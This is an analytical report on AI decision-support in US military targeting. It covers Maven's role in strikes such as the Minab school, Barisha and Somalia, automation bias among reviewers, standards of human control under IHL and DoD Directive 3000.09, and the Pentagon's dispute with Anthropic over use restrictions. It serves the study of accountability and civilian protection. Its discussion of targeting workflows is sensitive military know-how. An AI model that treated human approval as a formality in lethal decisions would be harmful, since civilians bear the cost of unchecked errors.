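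Some evidence suggests that the time saved goes into processing more targets. The European general described a thirtyfold rise in output, and unless the number of reviewers also rose thirtyfold, each target now gets less attention. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

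Critics argue that speed itself weakens checking. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed, and asks whether people deliberate faster when the decision cycle shortens. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears approval could become "a mere formality". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves list the risk that leaders who see software move information quickly will underestimate how much time and how many people a hard judgement needs. Staff may also skip their own cross-checks because they assume the system has done them.

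The two accounts can be tested at a given headquarters. If software frees time for judgement, the minutes spent reviewing each target should hold steady or rise as preparation gets faster, and reviewers should reject as many wrong nominations on busy days as on quiet ones. If a faster tempo weakens verification, both review time and the number of wrong nominations rejected should fall as the daily number of targets rises. Deliberate and dynamic targets need separate counts, because on a busy day commanders may simply be using a list they approved months before. Manson wants the public to know how short the decision cycles have become and whether people had enough time to decide. It would also be useful to know how old the newest evidence on each target was at the moment of the strike, because even a long review can rely on an old photograph.

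Logs could supply some of this, though they show how long a file was open better than how carefully anyone read it. Staff could get a clearer answer from an exercise in which they send the same reviewers files at two speeds, such as six and twelve an hour, with known trucks planted among them. About 80 planted trucks at each speed would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that reviewers reject.

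## Civilian harm and what is known of its causes

Checking whether a reviewer was right is much harder after a real strike than in an exercise where staff have planted a known truck, because armed forces keep secret most records of how they chose a target. The public evidence on AI and civilian harm consists of a few cases in which journalists and monitoring groups have reconstructed what happened in a strike, and one before-and-after comparison from Somalia.

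### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls differ. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which recounts a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. UN and Iranian officials cited in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* counted at least 168 dead, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports about 180.

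The Pentagon's findings have reached the public only through leaks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. US forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building, and Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same explanation from their own sources. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg learned in October that the full report had been nearly finished for months and would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It appears not to have been released by early December.

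All these accounts rely on unnamed officials, several of whom were describing the same investigation, so the reports corroborate one another less than their number suggests. Satellite images provide independent evidence. Amnesty International's analysis found that the wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Erfan, a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. It is therefore fairly certain that the error began with a database entry that still described the school as part of the base. There is no sign that the choice of weapon was at fault, since the missiles apparently hit where the staff had aimed them.

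Several people could have caught the error. Erfan writes that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Staff cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. CNN reported that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date. If CNN's sources are right, authorisation also failed, because the people approving strikes had reason to doubt the data and went ahead. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which IHL requires.

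People disagree about the part AI played, partly because they mean different things by it. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Kill Chain*, an essay on the bureaucracy of targeting, argues that language models neither detect targets nor match weapons to them, and that Maven processed a list with a bad entry on it. The essay separates language models from targeting too sharply, since a former Maven technology chief has described LLMs searching thousands of detections for patterns. But it is probably right about Minab. The site had been in a military database for years, so no model had to discover it, and there is little public evidence that a model selected it.

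A more plausible charge is that people relied on the software to catch mistakes. According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. If staff missed the problem because Maven did not flag it, that would be an error of omission. Erfan's headline makes a stronger claim than his text, which lists overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff. Sources who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account because overreliance on a tool is a human error.

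The two reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If commanders saw those alerts and dismissed them, another alert from Maven might have changed nothing. The alerts may also have stayed in one program while staff finalised the list in another.

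Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

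Military staff can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. *Kill Chain*, drawing on a book by the former Navy intelligence officer Jon Lindsay, describes how analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply agency and used three outdated maps to estimate its position. Their estimate was 440 metres off. The State Department knew the embassy had moved to the site they identified, but the military's database of facilities did not include the move, and each review of the target relied on the one before.

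### Barisha and the strikes of February 2024

In Minab the software apparently failed to flag a doubt, whereas near the Syrian village of Barisha, in October 2019, the reported problem was a detection. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was directed at it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, writes that Maven detected a vehicle which human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The men in the vehicle had been driving home from an olive press. Barakat, a farm labourer, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died.

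Katrina Manson's book on Maven is the source for the detection, and NPR is the source for the account of the men. The link between the detection and the men appears to depend on combining the two sources. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

If the vehicle was Barakat's, the model detected it correctly, and the error was in judging it a threat. It is not public whether a person or the software made that judgement, or what else the commander knew. The case also suggests that better detection does not always protect civilians. Had the model missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the three men would presumably have got home. A detector that finds more vehicles without getting better at distinguishing threats from civilians exposes more civilians to attack.

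Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly said this about individual strikes. Moore told Bloomberg that the command used computer vision to look for possible threats. According to local reports, the strikes killed up to three civilians. In a later review, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student.

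Both al-Rawi's death and the use of Maven are officially acknowledged, which is rare, but the cause is less clear than in Minab. Al-Rawi may have died because Maven or an analyst misidentified a building, because the building was a valid target and nobody knew he was near it, or because the staff knew civilians might be there and accepted the risk. The detection would be at fault only in the first case.

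### Somalia before and after Maven

A larger sample should be more informative than single cases. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven's models arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The strike and casualty counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

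| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. If strikes after 2017 had killed as many civilians on average as earlier ones, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to more strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

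The second part is statistically weak. If the fractions in the table mean 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four if the risk per strike had not changed. One or two very deadly strikes can also change the average number of deaths substantially.

Policy changed at about the same time as the technology. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Each change could raise the number of strikes and the risk to civilians in each one. Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes some months under the looser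 rules. Comparing those months with the first months of Maven would separate the effects of the policy and the technology better than comparing whole two-year blocks, though the number of strikes would be small.

Shabibi names these factors and does not claim that Maven caused the increase, but he points out that Maven was meant to find more targets faster. This complicates the usual correction for the number of strikes. Deaths in any additional strikes that Maven led to are among its effects, even if it made no single strike more dangerous. There are no such deaths if the looser rules led to all the additional strikes.

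The study's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is fair, but the figures do not rule out a reduction. If the new rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.60, an actual rate of 0.52 would mean that something, perhaps Maven, had saved lives. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without Maven, and the cases for and against it both depend on that number.

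The counts also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people collecting it changed halfway through the later period. If the new collectors found a larger share of the casualties, the recorded rate would rise even if the actual rate had not. Official figures are not an adequate substitute. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, with at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded.

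### How AI could reduce civilian harm

Defenders of AI can argue that it should be compared with people working without it, and that those people have a bad record. Before and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. *Kill Chain* recounts that none killed the intended person because the intelligence was imprecise, even though the bombs were precise. In Minab, too, the bad entry, the stranded note and the dismissed warnings were failures of ordinary databases and of people.

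In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, base their argument on such failures. They write that strikes usually kill civilians because forces mistake them for combatants or fail to notice them near a real target. They then look for software that could warn of each mistake. In the launcher search, one program could watch for people entering the blast area after the staff had finished its estimate, such as passengers of a bus that stops beside the trees. Another could warn that the track may have switched from the launcher to a truck when both passed under a bridge. These tools use the same computer vision as a target detector, but their alerts give the officer a reason to stop.

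Putting targets and the no-strike list on one map helps protect listed sites, because software can then check every target against every listed hospital and school each time either list changes. When they are in separate programs, somebody has to remember to compare them. The software check would still miss a school that nobody has listed. A language model could look for unlisted schools by searching around every target for signs such as a website or social media activity, both of which the school in Minab had. Few staffs have enough people to do this search themselves.

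The gain could be large where the problem is old data. Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 buildings in the invented target bank, which 20 analysts would need nearly 19 working days to recheck, have become homes, schools or clinics since they were entered. Suppose also that a program compares old and new satellite images and flags 90% of the buildings that have changed use and 5% of the others. It would flag 54 plus 297, or 351 buildings, which the same analysts could check in a little over one day. The program would miss six of the 60, but if a war were about to start and there were no time for a full recheck, all 60 would otherwise go unnoticed.

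Palantir has begun to make this argument itself. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection and connected it with the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. Answering questions from Airwars and The Intercept the same month, a spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", though this is a vendor's assurance. The new function for re-examining intelligence is more concrete, but there are no public figures on how many targets it has disqualified or how many of those disqualifications were right.

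The argument is convincing about what the software could do, but less so about how armed forces will use it. An alert won't protect civilians if a commander in a hurry can click past it, as CNN says happened before Minab. While Maven spread, the Pentagon was also cutting its staff working on civilian harm by about 90%. Those staff were the people most likely to ask for such tools and act on their warnings.

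There is some evidence that slower human decisions reduce harm. *Kill Chain* cites a study of the 2003 air operations centre by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who found that shifts under British officers had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British officers reconsidered risks before approving a strike and sometimes held the operation back. They also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so, as in Somalia, the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of other factors. A commander who wanted fewer civilian deaths could adopt stricter rules and still use the software.

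### The records that would settle it

Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The missing information mostly exists, or could, in the logs of command software and in military files. Someone with access would need, for each strike:

- how the target entered the system (a Maven detection, an old database entry, a report from a person), with the confidence score and any later change to the label;
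- the rules of engagement in force, and the rank of the person who approved the strike;
- the date of the newest evidence, the warnings the software displayed, and who dismissed them;
- what the military later concluded about civilian deaths, and why they happened.

Analysts need the same records for nominations that people or software rejected. Prevented strikes leave no casualties to count, so without these records a tool that prevented 50 bad strikes looks no better than one that prevented none. Knowing when each unit received Maven would also help, because a staggered rollout lets analysts compare units with and without it under the same rules.

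Reliably distinguishing a 14% risk of civilian casualties from a 20% risk takes about 600 strikes in each group. The Somalia study had only 217 strikes, but there were more than 13,000 targets in Iran, so sample size need not be an obstacle there. If MSS handled nearly all of those targets, there would be no group without it, and analysts would have to compare targets that came from detections with targets from older lists.

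The Pentagon sometimes publishes its conclusions about civilian deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress in which the Pentagon accepted that toll for two attacks in Yemen in 2025. But according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), US Africa Command has launched at least that many strikes there in 2026 and has shared neither casualty estimates nor assessments of civilian harm since 2025.

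## What counts as human control over a strike

People approved the strike that hit the school in Minab, so by the simplest standard it was under human control. Under stricter standards, human control also depends on what those people knew and whether they would have stopped the strike if the facts had been different.

In an invented case, an officer opens the file at 13:56 and approves a strike by the rocket battery at 14:00. The screen does not show her that a flagged vehicle with such a radio intercept is a launcher only 79% of the time. At 14:03 the analyst corrects "launcher" to "truck", but the correction never reaches the battery, and the rockets land at 14:08.

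### A person presses the button

Having a human "in the loop" means only that a strike cannot proceed until a person approves it. An officer's click meets this standard even if she approves the strike in one second without opening the file. Just Security notes that "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that acts by itself.

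Unlike the alternatives, the standard is one that software can enforce and investigators can check. It also prevents a detector's mistake from leading to a strike with nobody involved. Officials rely on it heavily. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the military ensures that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official adds that this has always been the case under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but the directive sets a different standard.

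### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of its policy, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The department can field a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself if senior officials approve it before development and again before fielding, and some defensive weapons are exempt from that review.

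The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. American diplomats told other governments in 2018 that the vagueness was deliberate, because no single level suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable, since a ship under attack by a dozen missiles cannot wait for someone to approve each interception, while a planned strike on a building can wait for several approvals. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity when it reissued the policy. Because of that ambiguity, the directive does not settle whether the officer's click is enough. One lawyer could call four minutes appropriate for a launcher that may soon leave, and another could call it far too short for a road full of civilian trucks.

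The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, may not apply to the Maven Smart System (MSS). It excludes unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems", and MSS cannot fire anything on its own. But under the directive's glossary, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it finds, cues or prioritises targets and leaves the selection to an operator. MSS connected to a rocket battery fits that description. If the Pentagon's lawyers treated the combination as one weapon, it would need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit. It would not need the senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. It is unclear from public documents whether the Pentagon treats MSS as part of a weapon.

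The department's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive reprints, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of AI generally. They therefore cover MSS under either reading, but they also leave "appropriate" undefined.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control" since 2013, at first without defining it closely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by adapting a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

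The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. One such reason here is that nobody should attack a civilian truck. Applying the condition means asking what the whole chain would do if the vehicle were a civilian truck. In this case it was, and the analyst found out five minutes before impact, but the rockets landed anyway. The chain failed to track the reason, even though the officer may have wanted very much to respect it. If the software had passed the correction to the battery in time, the same click at 14:00 would have been part of a chain that responded to the fact.

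Tracking comes in degrees, and the exercises with planted trucks offer a rough way to measure it. A headquarters that rejects 80% of the trucks responds to this reason better than one that rejects 30%. But the exercises test only one reason. A staff that rejects trucks reliably might still fail to notice a bus stopping beside a real launcher, which would need a separate test.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also recognise that others can hold them morally responsible for those effects. The officer presumably knows she is responsible, but she lacks the understanding if nobody has told her how often the detector is wrong on a busy road. The detector's developer may know the error rates without having heard of this road or feeling responsible for the strike. In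 that case, neither of them meets both requirements. An hour's training on the detector's recent mistakes might be enough to give the officer the understanding she needs.

On this account, having a person approve each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A weapon that attacks only warships, in a stretch of sea without other traffic, could be under such control even if nobody approved individual attacks, whereas the strike the officer approved was not. Some people will reject the account for that reason. A more practical difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. A commander who cares only about speed might have software that follows his wishes perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude that case by requiring the reasons to be moral. Somebody then has to say which reasons those are, and in war the law specifies some of them.

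### The legal duties behind the click

The IHL rule of distinction limits attacks to combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. IHL also includes a proportionality test, and article 57 of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I sets out duties of precaution for the people involved in an attack. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. It accepts the basic rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding but disputes some details.

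| Main duties in article 57, paraphrased | In the invented launcher search |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Compare the image with the intercept, and look again if a camera is free |
| Choose weapons and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians | Use the aircraft's small bomb if rockets would endanger more people |
| Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Hold fire while a full bus stands beside the trees |
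| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive | Get the 14:03 correction to the battery before launch |
| Warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it | Probably impossible, since the launcher would drive off |

Britain reads "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations at the time. Feasibility therefore depends partly on equipment, and good software can increase what is expected of its users. If a shared map lets an officer open last week's satellite image in ten seconds, she will find it harder to justify not looking than an officer who would have had to send for a print.

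The duty to verify also explains why the law sets no minimum probability for a strike. Suppose two vehicles each have a 79% chance of being a launcher. A drone could watch the first for ten more minutes with no downside, while the second is about to leave and no sensor is available. Firing at the first without using the drone looks like a breach of the duty to verify. Firing at the second might be lawful if 79% amounts to reasonable certainty, which is open to dispute. Under the protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and Britain takes this to mean substantial doubt that remains after someone has assessed the available information. Many people would consider a one-in-five chance of hitting an ordinary driver substantial.

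The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) that only people can make these legal judgements. It points out that the law binds the people who use a system and not the system itself. Software may estimate how many people are in the blast area, but a person has to decide whether that number is excessive. The ICRC warns that someone who attacks solely on the software's output acts as a "human rubber stamp". The officer must weigh all the information reasonably available, including that output.

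The ICRC does not oppose AI decision support tools. It accepts that careful use can speed up analysis and reduce civilian harm, and it wants armed forces to build software specifically to recognise civilians and protective emblems. It also wants states to ask first whether a given task should use such a tool at all, and to keep the tools out of nuclear command.

One of the ICRC's recommendations would change how armed forces test MSS and similar software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. The ICRC says these reviews must cover decision-support software that is part of how a weapon is expected to be used, and must take account of automation bias. It also wants a new review whenever a modification alters the software's function or effects. A new language model would presumably require one, and a new approval button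 might too. Software whose users keep changing their own workflows could therefore need constant reviews, unless states agree on which changes are too small to require one.

### What an approver has to know, do and be able to refuse

The officer has to know when the detector tends to be wrong, how old the newest evidence is and which reports share a source. She does not have to know how a neural network calculates a score, just as she does not have to know how a radar's circuits work. The ICRC asks for more than this. It wants interfaces that help users understand the causal link between inputs and outputs and the weight given to each dataset. Taken strictly, this might rule out most modern detectors, because even their developers can rarely give a full causal account of one detection. It would be more practical to require a record of the detector's recent errors.

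Suppose she needs two minutes to read the file, three to compare the intercept's position with the image, and four to telephone the analyst. A full check takes nine minutes, and she spent four. She had time for a full check, since the expected 30-minute stop left up to 22 minutes for review before the battery had to act. It would have ended at 14:05, and by then the analyst had found the mistake.

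If the officer hurried because ten other files were waiting, the headquarters, not the launcher, caused the shortage of time. Whether that excuses her is debatable. What is "feasible" depends partly on military circumstances, and the other ten vehicles may be real launchers. But the verification duty binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the planners chose how many nominations to send to one officer. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics of AI targeting raised the broader concern that people cannot keep up at a hearing in Washington in September.

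The officer who authorises a strike must also be able to refuse it, and her refusal has to hold. If later shifts can keep nominating the same target on the same evidence until somebody approves it, her refusal only delays the strike. A headquarters could require new evidence before a refused target is nominated again. It could also count how many refused targets it later struck without new evidence. The number of refusals means little by itself, because an officer who refuses nothing may be careless or may have received only well-supported nominations.

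Being able to refuse a strike includes being able to withdraw approval in the minutes after giving it. The officer in the example could have refused at 13:59, but at 14:03 she had no working way to withdraw her approval. The directive's policy for autonomous weapons is stricter on a related point, requiring a weapon to end an engagement or request more input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its operator intended. There is an obvious case for giving approved strikes a similar time limit, so that an approval based on a 13:56 picture does not authorise a launch at 15:00.

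### Whether the last approval can supply control

Admiral Cooper's claim that humans will always make the final decision is the usual American position. A respectable argument for it is that staffs have always prepared the choices. Few people would say that an intelligence officer who drew up a target list in 1991 decided which bridges to bomb, because the commander could reject any target and carried the responsibility. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS makes the same argument about software, placing responsibility for its lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command".

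Critics reply that people exercise control all along the chain, so the last person cannot supply what earlier steps left out. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made a version of this argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), before the current systems were in wide use. She observed that the pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb may never see the target. Before take-off, analysts, planners and lawyers have already done most of what makes the attack controlled and lawful. On this view, a debate about only the person who releases the weapon leaves out most of the human control over the strike.

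Ekelhof's observation helps both sides. If control was already spread out before AI, that cannot be an objection to AI now. But the software may make the steps less independent. When an analyst, a planner and a lawyer all rely on the same database entry and the same detector's label, their three checks can amount to one, as in the case of the trucks with long pipes. The ICRC raises a similar concern about several decision-support systems contributing to one decision.

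The disagreement is partly about the word "decision". The officer decided whether the battery would fire. Other people decided what she would see and which options she would have, and somebody connected the map to the battery without a way to cancel. She could not have fixed that connection at 14:00, however careful she was. But of these people, only she could have known that a bus had stopped beside the trees at 13:59, and only if she was looking.

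Some critics go further and treat final approval as a formality. The evidence supports this only for reviews that are rushed or that use the same evidence as the machine, but the critics are right that approval alone cannot provide control, so rules about it should come with rules about the earlier choices. For example, a named commander could sign off the detector's threshold and the weight given to speed, as commanders already do with rules of engagement. But when 30 people share control, each can easily assume that someone else is exercising it. Who is responsible for a wrongful strike in that case is a separate question.

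### International talks

No treaty deals specifically with decision-support software. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024, affirmed that international law, including international humanitarian law, applies to military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the subject. A second resolution, in December 2025, planned informal talks in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution binds states or defines how much control a person must have over a strike.

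The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, but it offers only preliminary recommendations on decision support. The difference is understandable, since a ban on software that sorts intelligence would be hard to define and harder to verify. The two sets of proposals overlap on one point, because the ICRC would forbid decision-support tools from feeding targets directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. A country could still accept every binding rule the ICRC proposes and let officers approve target files in five seconds.

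A smaller process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding blueprint that called for appropriate human involvement. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

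American allies also use different words. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three official formulas. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement". A British and an American officer at the same screen would therefore work under different phrases, but the difference may have little effect on what they do, because neither phrase specifies how long to look at a file or what to check.

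### The Pentagon's new rules and the Anthropic dispute

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In it he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He also ordered officials to require AI vendors, by contract, to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

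Anthropic's contract conflicted with the new clause. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

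Anthropic prohibited the use of its model for autonomous weapons because it considered AI not yet reliable enough, and for mass domestic surveillance because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that restrictions built into a model could make it fail during an operation. The underlying disagreement is about who should set limits. A company that knows its model's weaknesses may see a danger before the law addresses it. But a general who depends on the model has good reason to object to a private firm deciding which lawful missions it will support, and voters cannot remove the firm's managers.

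The courts have split, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from any business with it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and, according to Defense News, expressed concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

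Neither ruling determines how much human control a strike needs. The appeals court asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for calling Claude a risk under a 2018 procurement law. On their face, Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to help an officer who then approved the strike. How much the ban on autonomous warfare restricted the Pentagon therefore depended on what counts as human control. If a person's click is enough to make a strike non-autonomous, MSS could run almost the whole chain on Claude without breaking the contract. If control has to be meaningful, a headquarters that approves everything the software nominates comes close to what the company prohibited.

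President Trump extended the Pentagon's position to other agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or secretly alter it. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since a contractual limit is not the same as a technical ability to switch a model off. But a cautious vendor would probably read it as the firm does.

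The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is control over the software. The government could have full control of MSS in this sense even if the officer using it did not know that a label on her screen was doubtful.

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about the use of force.

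Such a law would also change what "any lawful use" allows. IHL does not mention AI, and the department can rewrite its own directive. A statutory requirement would bind both the department and its vendors until Congress changed it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, approved in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase from weapons to planning, which is much of what MSS is used for, though the draft still does not define that judgement. According to Liang, it does require that people be able to supervise the systems it covers and intervene, and that those systems record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

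Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the proposals in Congress still leave important gaps in civilian protection. Enforcement could also be weak, because the draft gives much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. Its announcement does not mention the text's AI provisions.

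## Who answers for a wrongful strike

In an invented example, a bomb destroys a two-storey building that the shared map labels "command post". A signals unit used the building until 2021, but it has since become a furniture workshop, and the bomb kills 19 people who work there.

An intelligence agency entered the building in its database in 2017 and last checked it in 2019. On the morning of the strike, a detection model marked two delivery vans in the yard as military trucks. The command software linked the detection to the old entry, and the screen showed only the detection date next to the label. The vans' confidence scores were low, but the staff had lowered the threshold a week earlier to avoid missing targets. An analyst confirmed the label in six minutes. A lawyer found the strike lawful on the assumption that only soldiers were inside. A colonel approved it, and a pilot dropped the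 bomb from 25 kilometres away.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Nobody had checked the entry since 2019 | Recheck it, or mark it as expired | Their employer, or a court martial if they are in uniform |
| Model builder | The model often mistakes vans for military trucks | Retrain it, or tell users the error rate | The customer, through the contract; possibly a civil court |
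| Software integrator | The screen shows only the newest date | Also show the date of the last full check | The customer, through the contract; possibly a civil court |
| Staff who set the threshold | A low threshold means more false alarms | Keep weak detections off the nomination list | Superiors and military discipline |
| Analyst | The label, and two blurred vehicles | Ask for a new image | Superiors and military discipline |
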